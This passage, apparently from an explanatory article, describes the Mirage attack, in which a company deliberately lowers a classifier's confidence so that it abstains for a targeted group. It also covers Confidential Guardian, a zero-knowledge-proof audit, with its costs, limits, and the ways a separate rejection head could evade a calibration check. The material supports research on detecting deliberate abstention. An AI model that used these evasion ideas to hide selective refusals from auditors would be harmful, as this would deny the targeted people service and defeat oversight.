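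An outside auditor can measure this gap on reference data, but a dishonest company could submit a different model for the audit or report false confidences. Confidential Guardian prevents this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the company prove it calculated the result correctly with the model it committed to, without revealing the model. The proof took 0.73 seconds per person for the census model. For a larger network that predicts age from photographs of faces, it would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph, so checking 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

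The audit works only if the reference data include enough of the targeted group. A large gap doesn't prove bad intent, because ordinary training can also leave a classifier miscalibrated. Rabanser and colleagues treat a large gap as a reason to investigate further.

The Mirage attack and its accompanying audit both concern softmax response. A separate rejection head would probably make the abuse easier, since a company could train the head to reject a group and leave the class probabilities alone. A calibration check on those probabilities would then show nothing wrong. Comparing the four cells group by group could still expose the abuse, because the targeted group would have many softmax-only inputs, nearly all classified correctly. The swap test would not detect Mirage, which lowers softmax response itself, so an auditor who suspects deliberate abstention needs both the calibration check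 and the swap test.
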